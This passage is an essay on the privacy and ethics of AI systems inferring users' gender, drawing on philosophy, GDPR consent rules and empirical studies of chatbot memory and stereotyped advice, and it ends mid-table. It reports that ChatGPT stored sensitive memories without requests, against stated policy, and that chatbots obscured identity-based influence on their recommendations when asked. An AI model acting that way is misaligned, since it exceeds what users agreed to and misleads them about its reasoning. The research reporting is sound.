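Even if Basu is right, it is unclear how far the argument applies to guesses about gender. The examples involve beliefs that place someone in a lower position, and "probably a woman" needn't do that. In *Can Beliefs Wrong?* (2018), Basu describes Mark Schroeder's view that a belief wrongs someone only when it falsely diminishes them. On that view, a correct and neutral guess wrongs nobody. *Doxastic wrongs, non-spurious generalizations and particularized beliefs* argues instead that a belief can wrong someone whether it is true or false, flattering or not. It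 is also unclear whether either view applies to a row in a database, which is not obviously a belief.

Another idea in the collection, from Berislav Marušić and Stephen White, fits software better. They distinguish treating people as informants, whose words contribute to a conversation, from treating them as sources of information, whose words are evidence about something. When a woman explains on a forum how to fix a bug, other members consider her explanation, while a gender classifier uses her phrasing only as evidence of her gender. That may be disrespectful, but spam filters also use messages as evidence, and few people mind. The disrespect is most serious when the guess affects how people receive what she wrote.

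Even if the sceptic is right about beliefs, running a classifier is an act, and it could still invade privacy. Munch proposes that every act that violates the right to privacy can be described as inquiry, which means wanting the answer to a question and taking steps to get it. A company that runs a gender classifier is inquiring, while a reader who happens to notice that a writer is a woman is not. Inquiry is only a necessary condition for a violation, since most inquiries are harmless, so deciding which questions are off limits still requires something like Rumbold and Wilson's test.

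A chatbot's estimate of a user's gender is harder to classify when nobody asked for it. Munch discusses a similar case from Andrei Marmor, in which Bob points an X-ray machine at a wall of Mary's house without trying to find anything out. Munch treats this as a negligent version of the same wrong. A developer who knows that a model estimates gender, but never checks what it does with the estimate, may be negligent in the same way.

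### Other people's data

The sceptic's argument is about what the writer shared, but a classifier also needs data from other people. *Predictive privacy* (Mühlhoff, 2021) describes how some US retailers tried to identify pregnant customers from their shopping. The retailers could train a model on what earlier customers had bought before they started buying baby products, then look for the same pattern in others. Without the earlier customers' data, a pregnant customer's own shopping would have revealed little.

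Mühlhoff says that someone's "predictive privacy" is violated when a system predicts sensitive information about that person, against their will or without their knowledge, using the data of many other people, and the prediction leads to decisions that affect anyone's well-being or freedom. Mühlhoff considers information sensitive because of what the prediction can do to the person, so even an internal "risk score" can qualify. A 2022 paper by Mühlhoff, *Predictive Privacy*, lists gender and sexual orientation among the traits that companies predict in this way.

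On this view, protecting privacy is partly a collective responsibility, because users who state their gender may help a company guess the gender of those who chose not to, and neither group can prevent this alone.

Mainz considers a similar case, in which Facebook infers the politics of someone without an account from what their friends have posted. Mainz replies that people make such inferences about their friends' friends all the time, and that a theory condemning them all would be extremely revisionary. If Facebook does wrong, it may be in how it uses the result, for instance to manipulate voters. The two views are closer than they first appear, because Mühlhoff's definition also requires the prediction to affect someone, and Mühlhoff sets aside whether an unused prediction would violate privacy. They differ over what to call the wrong, and over whether someone can object to the whole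 system or only to how its predictions are used.

### What differential privacy protects

The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork, who helped invent differential privacy, explains the method with an example. Suppose a medical study shows that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer that knows a man smokes infers that he is likely to get it and raises his premium. The study has cost him money, but by Dwork's standard it has not violated his privacy, because its conclusion would have been the same if he had not taken part.

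Differential privacy makes this standard exact. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data, and let M be a procedure that analyses a dataset and adds random noise to the result. M is differentially private if, for every set of possible results S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The number ε limits how much difference one person's data can make. Including that data can make any given result at most e^ε times as likely, which is about 11% more likely if ε is 0.1. For k people together, the limit grows to e^(kε). With the same ε and 100 people, that is e^10, or about 22,000, which is too large to be a real limit. The protection is deliberately weaker for large groups, because a method that also hid patterns shared by thousands of people would be useless for research.

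A gender classifier learns such patterns. A company could train one with differential privacy on the writing of a million people who had stated their gender, and nobody could learn much about any one of them from the finished model. The company could then run the model on the posts of a woman who was never in the data. Differential privacy protects the people whose data established the second line of the sceptic's three-line inference, "most people who write in that way are women", but it doesn't stop anyone from combining that line with another person's posts to guess their gender.

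Mühlhoff regards the finding about smoking as useful general knowledge, and contrasts it with a model that predicts a rare, incurable disease from easily obtained data. Publishing such a model would let insurers and employers test anyone for it. *How machine learning methods that claim to protect privacy fuel discrimination*, an article on Mühlhoff's website, calls differential and predictive privacy "antagonists". That seems too strong, because differential privacy protects the contributors from a real danger, and a classifier trained without it could guess a stranger's gender just as well. But it is misleading for a company to offer differential privacy as an answer to people who object to the guess.

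### From one friend to millions of users

Suppose two friends have played chess online for years. One realises from the other's messages that she is a woman, and says nothing. Mainz would see no privacy violation. Rumbold and Wilson would probably agree, unless the friend knew that she was hiding her gender and set out to discover it. The guess exists only in the friend's memory, the friend has little power over her, and conversation would probably reveal a mistake.

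Suppose the company that runs the chess site makes the same guess about each of its two million users and stores the results. Mainz says that making inferences about many people is not different in principle. But anyone with access to the database could list all the women who play late at night, or everyone in a town who is probably female and under 20, which two million separate friends couldn't do. The company may not have planned such searches when it made the guesses, but a later owner, a hacker or a court might run them.

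Scale also weakens one excuse for guessing. The friend may have no reason to think this particular woman minds, but if even 1% of the company's users want to keep their gender private, that is 20,000 people. The company can therefore be practically certain that it is guessing against some people's wishes, even though it doesn't know whose.

People can't easily scrutinize platforms in return. Singh, Polyzou and colleagues point out in *Social Media Data* that platforms generate new data about users without their knowledge, and that users cannot remove or change some of it. In *Predictive privacy*, Mühlhoff (2023) calls the resulting advantage of platforms over society "prediction power". Individuals are gaining some of this power as it becomes cheaper. Chen, Zhang and colleagues built a system that starts from little more than a name and a workplace and reconstructs a detailed profile from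 public sources in ten minutes, for under three dollars. Over 90% of the facts in its profiles were correct.

### When gender is harmless to know

Most people reveal their gender to everyone they meet, through their names, voices and clothes. Under Rumbold and Wilson's test, guessing it therefore often doesn't invade privacy, because an observer usually has no reason to think that the person wants to keep it private. Rumbold and Wilson similarly argue that analysing tweets to find out who has flu may be permissible, because flu carries little stigma and the users are already tweeting about their symptoms.

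Rumbold and Wilson add that the majority's attitude doesn't settle what it is reasonable to expect. A photograph of a married woman with her hair down may seem trivial to most people in an English village but be deeply private to her if she is an Orthodox Jew, so people should consider whether someone might belong to a minority with different norms. The same applies to gender, because people who want to keep theirs private are probably overrepresented among those who leave the gender field blank, whose gender a company has to guess.

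A woman might write under a neutral pseudonym in a forum that is hostile to women. Her colleagues and family know her gender, so it is no secret in general, but what matters is who receives the information. If another member runs her posts through a language model and announces the result, the information reaches the people she was keeping it from. That is a wrong in addition to the harassment that follows, which a sceptic can say is the real wrong, because she chose the pseudonym so that she wouldn't have to depend on the harassers' restraint.

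The guess can also help someone find out who she is. If the forum has 900 men and 100 women, correctly labelling a member "woman" rules out 900 people, while correctly labelling a member "man" rules out only 100. A few more clues may then be enough to identify her. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent with web access 40 anonymised search histories, after removing logs where users identified themselves. The agent named 10 people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public evidence. In a separate test, Claude 4.5 linked anonymised records to the right person in 16 of 20 cases without being asked to identify anyone.

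For a transgender woman, the sensitive fact may be the change in her gender label. Suppose her writing changed after her transition, and a classifier labels her posts male up to 2019 and female from 2020. Either label alone would reveal little, but together they suggest that she is transgender, which she may never have told her current readers. Such an inference may be wrong, since people's writing changes for many other reasons, such as a new job or hobby. It also requires someone to have kept the old posts or labels. A company that lets her correct her gender but keeps a log of the change has recorded the same sensitive fact.

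Mühlhoff cites research from 2013 that predicted sexual orientation from Facebook data. Sexual orientation is even more sensitive in a country that criminalises homosexuality, where the police may receive the guess and the person can't simply correct a mistake or leave the platform. A company that makes the guess only to choose advertisements has still created a record that the state can demand. Rumbold and Wilson accept that other considerations can justify infringing someone's privacy, but better advertising could hardly outweigh the risk of prison.

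### False guesses and the accuracy dilemma

A straight man whom the software labels gay is also in danger in that country, though the software has revealed nothing true about him. Scholars disagree about whether it has violated his privacy. Mainz finds it strange to say that producing a false belief about people could violate their right to privacy. Mühlhoff's definition includes false predictions because they can do as much damage as true ones.

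Munch's answer depends on the distinction between having privacy and having a right to it. In Munch's example, Shoshana reads Linda's diary but reasons so badly that she forms only false beliefs. Linda's privacy is intact, but Shoshana has still violated her right to it by trying to find out. The comparison with public posts is imperfect, since reading someone's diary is wrong in itself. But it suggests that a false guess violates the right to privacy only if the attempt to find out was already wrong. If the attempt was permissible, the false label is a different kind of wrong, a misrepresentation. Marmor's account of privacy, which Rumbold and Wilson adopt, bases the right on people's interest in having reasonable control over how they present themselves. Both exposure and misrepresentation can harm that interest.

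A more accurate classifier misrepresents fewer people with wrong guesses but may expose more people with right ones. If 1,000 people all want to keep their gender private, a classifier that is right 80% of the time exposes 800 of them and misrepresents 200. At 95% accuracy, it exposes 950 and misrepresents 50.

The sceptic can fairly reply that most people don't mind a correct guess, so greater accuracy does help them. Suppose that a share c of users want to keep the trait private, that the classifier is right with probability a, and that every wrong guess counts as a harm. Then

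share harmed = c + (1 − c)(1 − a)

If c is 5%, raising the accuracy from 80% to 95% cuts the share of people harmed from 24% to just under 10%. But even a perfect classifier would still harm 5% of people, all of whom had wanted to keep the trait private.

The formula counts all harms equally, which is unrealistic. Being labelled a man may make no difference to the woman in the hostile forum, or may even protect her by keeping her gender hidden, so a more accurate classifier is more dangerous for her.

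## What consent can cover when the trait is inferred later

Some people mind a correct guess about their gender and others don't, so a company could guess the gender only of people who agree to it. Consent works well when someone hands over a known fact for a known purpose, such as an address for a delivery. It is harder to apply to inference, because people have to agree before anyone knows what their writing will reveal.

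The EU's main data protection law, the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, requires an organisation that relies on consent to be able to show that people gave it. According to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB)'s *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020), consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and people must be able to withdraw it. Consent is only one of six legal grounds for using personal data, so a company may not need it, but these conditions are a good test of what any consent can cover.

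Consent must be unambiguous. According to the EDPB's *Consent under GDPR* (2026), people have to take a clear step to signal agreement, so scrolling through a page doesn't count. By that standard, posting a review isn't consent to a guess about the reviewer's gender, even if the review is public.

### What people can know in advance

For consent to be informed, a company has to tell people what kind of data will be used, who will use it and why. A company could disclose that it will estimate members' gender from their posts, but members still couldn't tell which posts would reveal it. A woman can avoid mentioning her husband, but she can hardly monitor how often she writes "for" and "with", two words that helped an early classifier tell women's writing from men's.

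Informed consent is still possible. A patient can consent to a blood test without knowing the result or understanding the chemistry, as long as she knows what the laboratory is testing for. Similarly, someone could consent to having her gender estimated from her forum posts to choose advertisements. Agreeing to "personalisation" is more like letting the laboratory test a blood sample for anything, because the term doesn't specify which traits will be inferred.

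The requirement that consent be specific is meant to prevent such open-ended agreements. The EDPB gives "improving user experience" as an example of a purpose that is too vague, and wants organisations to ask separately about each purpose. But companies often find uses for data long after they have collected it. Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, conclude that advance notice is impossible when the value of the data lies in uses nobody has anticipated. A company that thinks of a new use can sometimes solve this by asking users again, but many former users will never answer, and the company can't treat their silence as consent.

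Barocas and Nissenbaum also describe a "transparency paradox", in which a notice can't be both simple and faithful because the details that matter would confuse even sophisticated users. For example, "We infer your gender from your activity" is an easily understood description of X's gender guesses, but it leaves out how much X draws on besides users' posts.

### Refusing and withdrawing

Consent is freely given only if people can refuse without being harmed. The EDPB gives the example of a photo-editing app that people can't use unless they agree to location tracking and targeted advertising. Editing photos requires neither, so the consent is invalid. A forum would have the same problem if members had to leave unless they let it guess their gender for advertising. Leaving may be a minor inconvenience for some members, but others may lose most of their customers.

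Chatbots are a harder case because a company can't switch off an estimate that the model makes as a by-product of reading the question. It could still let users choose whether the estimate is stored or used for anything else.

Under Article 7 of the GDPR (reproduced at gdpr-info.eu), withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, but withdrawal doesn't make earlier uses of the data unlawful. Deleting the original text may not remove what a company inferred from it. A gender label can be stored in a separate database field, and deleting a post doesn't change the weights of a classifier already trained on it.

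ChatGPT's memory feature carries details from one conversation into later ones, and OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes the several steps needed to delete a detail fully. Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory saved from it, so a user has to delete both, and also remove the information from any files and connected apps that contain it. The "Don't mention this again" option makes ChatGPT mention a detail less often but leaves the source in place. Users can read a summary of what ChatGPT has stored, but the summary may omit some of it.

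OpenAI offers stronger controls. Temporary chats create no memories unless the user saves them as regular chats. If users stop ChatGPT from using their chat history, OpenAI schedules what it has derived from that history for deletion within 30 days. But the original chats remain, and ChatGPT may create new memories from them if the user turns the feature back on. Users also can't withdraw consent to a particular conclusion unless they know ChatGPT has drawn it.

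### Why one person's refusal protects little

A company can learn to guess a person's gender without that person's help. Barocas and Nissenbaum call this the "tyranny of the minority", because the few people who disclose a trait make it possible to infer the trait in everyone else. Their example is the US retailer Target, which tried to identify pregnant customers from their shopping. It learned the pattern from women who had used its baby shower registry, and they must have been a tiny proportion of its customers.

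Invented numbers show how little one refusal can matter. Suppose a forum has a million members and 10,000 of them state their gender. The company trains a classifier on those members' posts and runs it on the other 990,000. Suppose also that its accuracy depends on the number n of members who state their gender:

accuracy = 90% − 100%/√n

With 10,000 such members, the classifier is right 89% of the time. If half of them had refused, it would still be right 88.6% of the time. If just one had refused, the expected number of correct guesses among the other 990,000 members would fall by about half a guess.

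Leaving the field blank doesn't protect a member much either, because the company still has an 89% chance of guessing correctly. The blank can even be a clue to her gender. On a forum with equal numbers of women and men, if 60% of the women but only 30% of the men leave the field blank, two-thirds of the blank fields belong to women.

The argument is strongest against consent to disclosure. Consent can still work when a company applies a model to someone. If the company also needed each member's permission to run the classifier on their posts, and respected a refusal, refusing would protect a member from the guess no matter how many others had stated their gender. Users would, however, have to trust the company to leave their posts out.

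Barocas and Nissenbaum's argument also depends on the people who disclose a trait being roughly representative. People who state their gender online may write differently from those who don't, in which case the classifier will make more mistakes about the second group.

Language models make the minority's role even larger. An off-the-shelf model has learned how women and men write by training on text from people who may never have visited the forum. Even if all million members refused to state their gender, the company could still use the model to guess it.

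### What ChatGPT stored about its users

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined what ChatGPT's memory feature had stored about 80 regular users, mostly from the US and Europe. The participants requested copies of their data from OpenAI and donated them to the researchers. The data contained 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the 80 participants.

Dash and colleagues searched the user's message before each entry for phrases such as "remember", "store" and "add to memory" to find out who had initiated the entry. They found a request for only 84 entries, or 4%, and concluded that ChatGPT had created the other 96% unilaterally. The search could have missed some requests, because the phrases listed in the paper are all English and 30 of the 65 users wrote mainly in other languages. But even if it missed three requests for every one it found, users would have requested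 fewer than a fifth of the entries.

OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT may save useful details without being asked. Someone who knows this and leaves memory on has arguably agreed to it, so the 96% doesn't measure how often consent was absent. But they agreed to memory in general, before knowing what ChatGPT would save.

Dash and colleagues classified 28% of the entries as containing personal data and 7% as containing special category data, which the GDPR gives extra protection. This category includes health and religion, but not gender. Over half of the participants had at least one entry with special category data, most often about health, although OpenAI's policy was that ChatGPT should not store sensitive information unless a user asked. About 144 of the 2,050 entries were sensitive, and users had visibly requested only 84 entries of any kind, so at least 60 of the sensitive entries had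 no detected request.

This calculation relies on GPT-4o's labels. When two of the researchers checked 100 entries, they agreed with each other 88% of the time and with the model's labels only 74% of the time. With that much disagreement, the true share of special category data could be well above or below 7%. The figure for personal data probably understates what the law covers, because the GDPR counts any information about an identifiable person as personal data, which should include most of what ChatGPT stores about a user.

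Most of the entries restated what users had said rather than inferring something new. The paper describes 84% as directly grounded in what users had said, but by its own definition this figure seems to be the average share of an entry's words that also appeared in the user's history, including earlier memories. GPT-4o's ratings are more informative. It rated 77% of the entries as stated by users directly or in other words, 14% as following logically from what users had said, and 9% as having weak support or none. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT stored that the user liked Nirvana. The study is therefore better evidence about storing users' statements than about inferring things they haven't said.

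It gives no separate figure for gender, but some of the entries it quotes incidentally record the user's gender. When a user asked for cheap meals that would provide more energy, ChatGPT stored that the user wanted to improve "his energy levels". If the user had never mentioned being a man, this entry preserved a guess about gender for later conversations.

The 96% describes ChatGPT's older memory system. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announced a new version in June 2026, the older system saved memories only during a conversation. The new version combines information from many chats in the background and revises it over time, without relying on explicit requests. Users can read and correct a summary, but they may find it harder to trace a conclusion drawn from dozens of chats to a message they could delete.

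### How people react to inferences from their own chats

Dash and colleagues studied what ChatGPT had stored, whereas Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) studied how users felt about inferences drawn from their chats. For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, a study led by Carnegie Mellon University, they built a program that read a person's exported ChatGPT history and inferred things the person had not stated. Eighteen regular users then rated 215 of these inferences about themselves. Each person chose about half of the inferences they rated, and the program added others it scored as especially sensitive.

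Participants rated their comfort at 4 out of 5 on average. In a questionnaire afterwards, they scored 4.3 for feeling interested and 1.7 for feeling upset. One compared the experience to reading a journal. Still, 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

Among inferences that people found intrusive, comfort averaged 3.2 for those they had expected and only 1.7 for those that surprised them. This complicates consent, because people who sign a form in advance can't learn from it which conclusions will surprise them.

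Participants were also uncomfortable when the program misrepresented them. They rated 22 inferences as both inaccurate and uncomfortable. In one case, a participant had pasted a job description into ChatGPT, and the program treated a detail from it as a fact about the participant. Another 15 inferences were accurate but uncomfortable. One participant, shown a conclusion about legal records and gender identity, called it "a little bit of a violation".

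People's comfort also varied with who would use the inferences and for what. It averaged 3.8 when ChatGPT's provider used them to improve conversations, 2.6 when advertisers used them to target advertisements and 2.3 when other companies' tools used them to act on the person's behalf. Each question combined a recipient with a purpose, so the ratings can't show whether people objected to advertisers or to advertising. The difference still suggests that agreeing to a chatbot's use of an inference doesn't imply agreeing to an advertiser's, which matters now that OpenAI has introduced advertisements based on conversations. The difference may also help explain why X users, whose gender the platform guesses for advertising, were more critical.

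A sample of 18 can reveal kinds of reaction that researchers had not thought of, and it can detect large differences between two options when the same people rate both, as they did here. It can't show how common a reaction is. Even if the 18 had been a random sample, the 14 who felt some discomfort would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 52% to 94%. The 215 ratings add little precision because they come from only 18 people. A group that makes up 3% of users would be missing from more than half of random samples of this size.

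The participants were also younger than average, knew a lot about AI and were willing to upload their chat histories to a research tool, which probably excluded some of the people who would have been most upset. They could inspect each inference and the messages behind it, whereas a company may show its users neither. Their curiosity outweighed their distress, but that may not hold for people who discover that a company has been acting on such guesses for years.

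### Alternatives to consent in advance

Monteiro and colleagues suggest asking users for approval after the software has drawn a conclusion about them. A user would see each new inference with the messages behind it, and could reject it before the chatbot used it. Companies would need further permission for each outside recipient and purpose. People could then judge an actual conclusion instead of trying to foresee one, but the researchers acknowledge that users might have to answer many questions. The software must also guess someone's gender before it can ask about the guess, so this approach does not help people who object to the guessing itself. And an estimate inside a language model may never be put into a statement that a user could approve.

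Limits on how inferred traits are used would protect even people who never see a notice. A law could forbid employers to use gender inferred from applicants' writing, whatever the applicants had signed. Barocas and Nissenbaum compare this to medicine, where experts must judge a study's risks reasonable before patients receive a consent form, so consent is not the patients' only protection. Deciding which uses to forbid is difficult because some people will want a service that others find offensive. Such limits would also let a company keep the inferred trait, which could still leak or expose someone.

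Placing duties on the company addresses the inference more directly. The EDPB holds that consent doesn't excuse a company from the GDPR's requirements of fairness, necessity and proportionality. A company would have to explain why it needs a person's gender before asking for permission to infer it. This shifts the work from users to the company, the only party that knows how the system operates. It is probably the best approach for chatbots, whose users can't see or test the model's estimate, but it depends on regulators who can check what companies tell them.

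When a company has a good reason to know someone's gender, it can ask, as Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues recommended to Twitter. The person then knows what the company is recording and can decline. Asking can't reveal something about herself that she has never considered, as an inference about health might, but most people already know their gender. Asking protects people who decline only if the company leaves their fields blank instead of using everyone else's answers to guess theirs. Requiring separate permission to train a classifier on the answers wouldn't prevent this guessing, because a small consenting minority would provide enough data.

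## Stereotypes in the guess and in the treatment that follows

The effects of a gender guess depend largely on how the system uses it, whether or not the user agreed to it. A chatbot that guesses a user is a woman may recommend different films, give different career advice or write letters in a different tone. Stereotypes can affect both the guess and how the chatbot then treats the user.

### Two separate steps

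Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, define stereotypes as "overgeneralizations of an individual's personal characteristics based on their demographic group". Software can overgeneralise when it guesses gender from a taste or a style of writing, for example by inferring that a user who likes clothing design is probably a woman. It can also overgeneralise when it treats people according to their gender, for example by predicting that a woman will care more about flexible hours than about salary.

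A system can use stereotypes to guess a user's gender without using them to decide how to treat the user, and vice versa. A French chatbot that guesses a user's gender from her hobbies, and uses the guess only to choose between *prêt* and *prête*, stereotypes only in the guess. A model that recommends a lower salary to someone who has said she is a woman stereotypes only in the treatment. So correcting a wrong guess may not help much. A man whom a chatbot mistook for a woman would stop getting advice meant for women, but advice meant for men may suit him no better.

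A chatbot can also respond to the hobby itself. If it recommends a fashion documentary to someone who has been asking about clothing design, it may not have guessed their gender. This is often hard to distinguish from stereotyping in experiments.

Knowing a stereotype is different from applying it. Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026), in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, asked 304 people in the US about 316 physical descriptions, such as "a defined jawline". Participants rated how likely someone would be to say that a woman, a man or a non-binary person had each feature, and they linked 53% of the descriptions significantly more strongly with one gender than with the others. The question was about what other people would say because someone can know a stereotype without believing it. A language model also needs to know stereotypes to understand novels and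 jokes, but applying them to the person it is talking to causes problems.

### People whose writing does not fit

Gender classifiers rely on average differences between women's and men's writing, and many people don't write like the average for their gender. Bamman, Eisenstein and Schnoebelen (2014) studied these people in *Gender Identity and Lexical Variation in Social Media*. They collected tweets by about 14,000 users, inferred each user's gender from their first name, and trained a classifier that predicted this gender from the tweets with 88% accuracy.

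They also grouped the users by vocabulary, without using gender. Many of the groups were mostly women or mostly men, but some of these did not match the overall averages. For example, a group that was mostly women could rarely use a kind of word that women used more than men overall. Several styles were more common among women and several among men, so neither gender had a single style.

Bamman and colleagues then looked at users whose writing didn't fit the classifier's pattern for their gender. Women who wrote in ways the classifier associated with men had fewer women among their Twitter contacts than other women did, and the equivalent was true of men. People may pick up the style of those they talk to, or they may seek out people who share their interests. Either way, the classifier's mistakes are related to whom people talk to. A woman who works and talks mainly with men is probably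 more likely than other women to be labelled "male", and any treatment based on the label will be wrong for her more often.

### Hobbies as evidence of gender

Neplenbroek and colleagues built 14,000 conversations from templates to test whether stereotyped topics change a chatbot's estimate of its user. A simulated user gave a short greeting and then asked about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits over six rounds. Some greetings included a statement such as "I'm a woman", while others gave no personal details. The topics were either neutral, such as bread, or stereotypically linked to one group, such as beer for men and clothing design for women. The conversations covered age, race and social class as well as gender. The researchers ran them on Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2, three small models that anyone can download.

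Neplenbroek and colleagues measured each model's estimate in three ways. The first was a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the model's activations for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest sum. They trained the probes on the greetings alone, and the possible answers included "no information". To get a reading later in a conversation, they temporarily added the words "I think the gender of this user is" and applied the probe to the activations that followed.

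The second measure was surprisal, which is higher for words that the model considers less likely:

surprisal = −log(probability)

The researchers checked which gender term had the lowest surprisal after the same added words. The third measure was what the model told the user when asked directly, "What is my gender?", and when asked indirect questions, such as what to wear to a black tie wedding.

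When the user hadn't stated a gender, six rounds of stereotypically female topics raised the share of conversations in which Llama's probe classified the user as female from 0.1% to 20.0%. Stereotypically male topics raised the share classified as male from 0.3% to 10.9%. OLMo's probe responded to male topics but not to female ones. Gemma's probe classified the user as female in 92.6% of conversations about female topics. But after six rounds on neutral subjects such as bread, it also classified 35.6% of users as female and 60.6% as male, and almost never returned "no information". Gemma may have formed an estimate without evidence, or the probe may work poorly on conversations much longer than the greetings it was trained on.

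Surprisal has a similar weakness. In every neutral conversation, "female" had the lowest surprisal of any gender for Llama, which seems to reflect a general tendency to produce the word more than an inference about the user. For both measures, the difference between stereotyped and neutral conversations is therefore more informative than the absolute values.

Stereotyped topics could also override what users had said about themselves. The table shows the probe's output at the end of conversations whose topics clashed with the user's stated gender.

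| Model | Stated gender | Topics | Probe gave stated gender | Probe gave gender of the topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Woman | Male | 55.0% | 38.6% |
| Llama | Man | Female | 60.6% | 28.6% |
| Llama | Non-binary | Female | 89.3% | 1.0% |
| Gemma | Woman | Male | 69.0% | 29.4% |
| Gemma | Man | Female | 55.8% | 41.4% |
| Gemma | Non-binary | Female | 37.1% | 59.8% |

With neutral topics, Llama's probe had classified only 0.4% of the women as male, so the topics account for nearly all of the 38.6%. Non-binary users fared worst with Gemma, whose probe switched away from their stated gender in most conversations about female or male topics.

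This showed up much less in the models' answers. When asked directly for the user's gender, no model named the one associated with the topics in any reported result where the user hadn't stated a gender. Gemma mentioned only women in 40.2% of its answers to indirect questions after female topics, up from 20.4% after neutral ones, but Llama's figure rose by less than three percentage points. A change inside a model can therefore have little effect on its answers, and asking a chatbot to name your gender is a poor way to find out whether it is using a guess.

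Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, found that several popular chatbots also obscured the influence of race on their recommendations when users asked. The chatbots gave racially stereotyped recommendations both to users who stated their race and to those who only hinted at it. Kantharuban and colleagues argue that a chatbot should disclose when a user's identity has affected its recommendations, since many people want personal recommendations and can't otherwise distinguish them from bias.

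### Changing the estimate inside the model

Neplenbroek and colleagues also tried to correct the models by steering, which means changing the activations while the model runs. They multiplied the probe's weights for the answer they wanted by a constant and added the result to the activations in ten of the model's layers.

Steering towards the user's stated identity worked well, giving that group the lowest surprisal in more than 77% of conversations and, for many groups, in all of them. The steering constant had to be set carefully, because steering too hard produced broken answers consisting only of the group's name.

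When users hadn't stated an identity, the researchers steered the model towards "no information", but this largely failed. The internal estimate weakened for some groups, but answers to indirect questions generally mentioned the stereotyped group more often than before. This is possibly because the probe had learned "no information" from greetings such as "Hello", so its weights may represent a plain greeting better than the absence of a view about gender.

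Even successful steering corrects only the guess. The test measured how often answers mentioned the right group, not whether the advice suited the user. A man who likes clothing design could still get recommendations meant for a typical man.

Yan, Wu and Le (2026) later partly replicated these results on other models in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*. They asked five models, including Qwen3 and Phi-4, to recommend five films at the end of a conversation, and compared conversations containing cues to a race, gender or age group with matched neutral ones. Depending on the model, the cues significantly changed the recommendations for four to seven of the nine groups. Cues to being Black or to being a child had a significant effect on all five models, but cues to gender did not.

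Yan and colleagues then removed the part of the activations that gender cues had added. In one test on Mistral, the share of gender-stereotyped films fell by 17 percentage points, or nearly one film in each list of five. The method didn't reduce that share on Llama. Telling the model to ignore demographics generally had a smaller effect in tests on two models, and it sometimes moved Mistral's recommendations in the wrong direction.

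The Mistral result is good evidence that a cue influences the recommendation through the model's activations, but it doesn't prove that those activations represent a belief about the user's gender. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that a cue also has its own topic, so a conversation about clothing could lead the model to recommend films about clothing without guessing anything about the user.

### What women and men are told to ask for

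Treatment is easier to study than guessing, because researchers can tell the model the person's gender and see what changes. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) did this in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, using 86,000 requests for advice on negotiating a job offer. In 6,000 of them, the candidate stated a gender. In the other 80,000, a first name and matching pronouns indicated it. Those 80,000 were split equally among OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 3.3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Qualifications, experience and occupation were the same for women and men.

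All four models recommended lower salary targets for women. The gap ranged from $1,594 for Llama to $15,915 for Claude and averaged $5,820, or about $2,500 without Claude. Born and colleagues therefore put more weight on the consistent direction of the gap than on its average size. In the smaller study, where candidates stated their gender, the gap was $2,408. The four models also gave men a wider target salary range.

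The models' other priorities also differed by gender. In the open-ended advice of the smaller study, 80% of mentions of childcare support were in advice to women, and 89% of mentions of client engagement were in advice to men. In the larger study, each model ranked the same 25 terms of employment. Remote work and parental leave had more than twice the odds of a higher ranking when the candidate was a woman, while share options, relocation assistance and severance pay ranked higher for men. None of the requests mentioned children, family duties or a wish to work from home.

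These differences closely followed common beliefs about gender roles. Born and colleagues asked 500 US adults how strongly they associated each of the 25 terms with being a breadwinner or a caregiver. The more people linked a term with caregiving, the more the models favoured it for women (the correlation had a magnitude of 0.71). Many of the terms are reasonable to negotiate, so a woman advised to ask for flexible hours has little reason to suspect that a man would have been told about share options.

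Other kinds of advice may differ less systematically. Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Do LLMs Have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?*, took questions about education, jobs, money and health from online forums and added the asker's gender. Within each subject, the models gave women and men similar amounts of information overall. On most individual questions one gender got a better answer, which could matter to someone who asks only once, but these advantages often cancelled out. This pattern is weaker evidence of stereotyping than a consistent gap, because a chatbot's answers can vary in quality even when someone asks the same question twice.

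### Whether writing alone leads to worse advice

Born and colleagues signalled gender through statements, names and pronouns, not through writing style. Their results don't show that a woman who writes to a chatbot without revealing her gender gets worse advice. The model would first have to infer her gender from her writing and then treat her differently because of it.

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, tested models in conditions closer to ordinary use. They took 8,011 real conversations with chatbots by people who had reported their own gender, and added the same question to the end of each. The questions concerned medicine, law, politics, government benefits and salaries. Both models they tested, Llama 3 and Qwen3, were less likely to tell women than men that they qualified for benefits, although the rules didn't depend on gender.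 But Llama 3 recommended higher salaries to women, the reverse of what Born and colleagues found with names. The largest salary gap between any two groups was just over $400.

Kearney and colleagues attribute such differences to the model's hidden guesses about users. Their design does not rule out other explanations. Women and men may have talked about different subjects before the added question, and the researchers did not check whether any users had stated their gender.

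In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) repeated much of this test with newer models and a second collection of conversations. They found many statistically significant but small differences. Where salary recommendations differed significantly, the gap between the two most distant groups averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. Recommendations could differ by as much as $20,000 between individual conversations.

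The subject of the earlier conversation mattered more than who had written it. Talking about luxury travel raised the recommended salary, while talking about a tight budget or a job search lowered it. For Google's Gemma 3, the average difference between two users' recommended salaries was:

| | Same demographic group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,483 | $1,508 |
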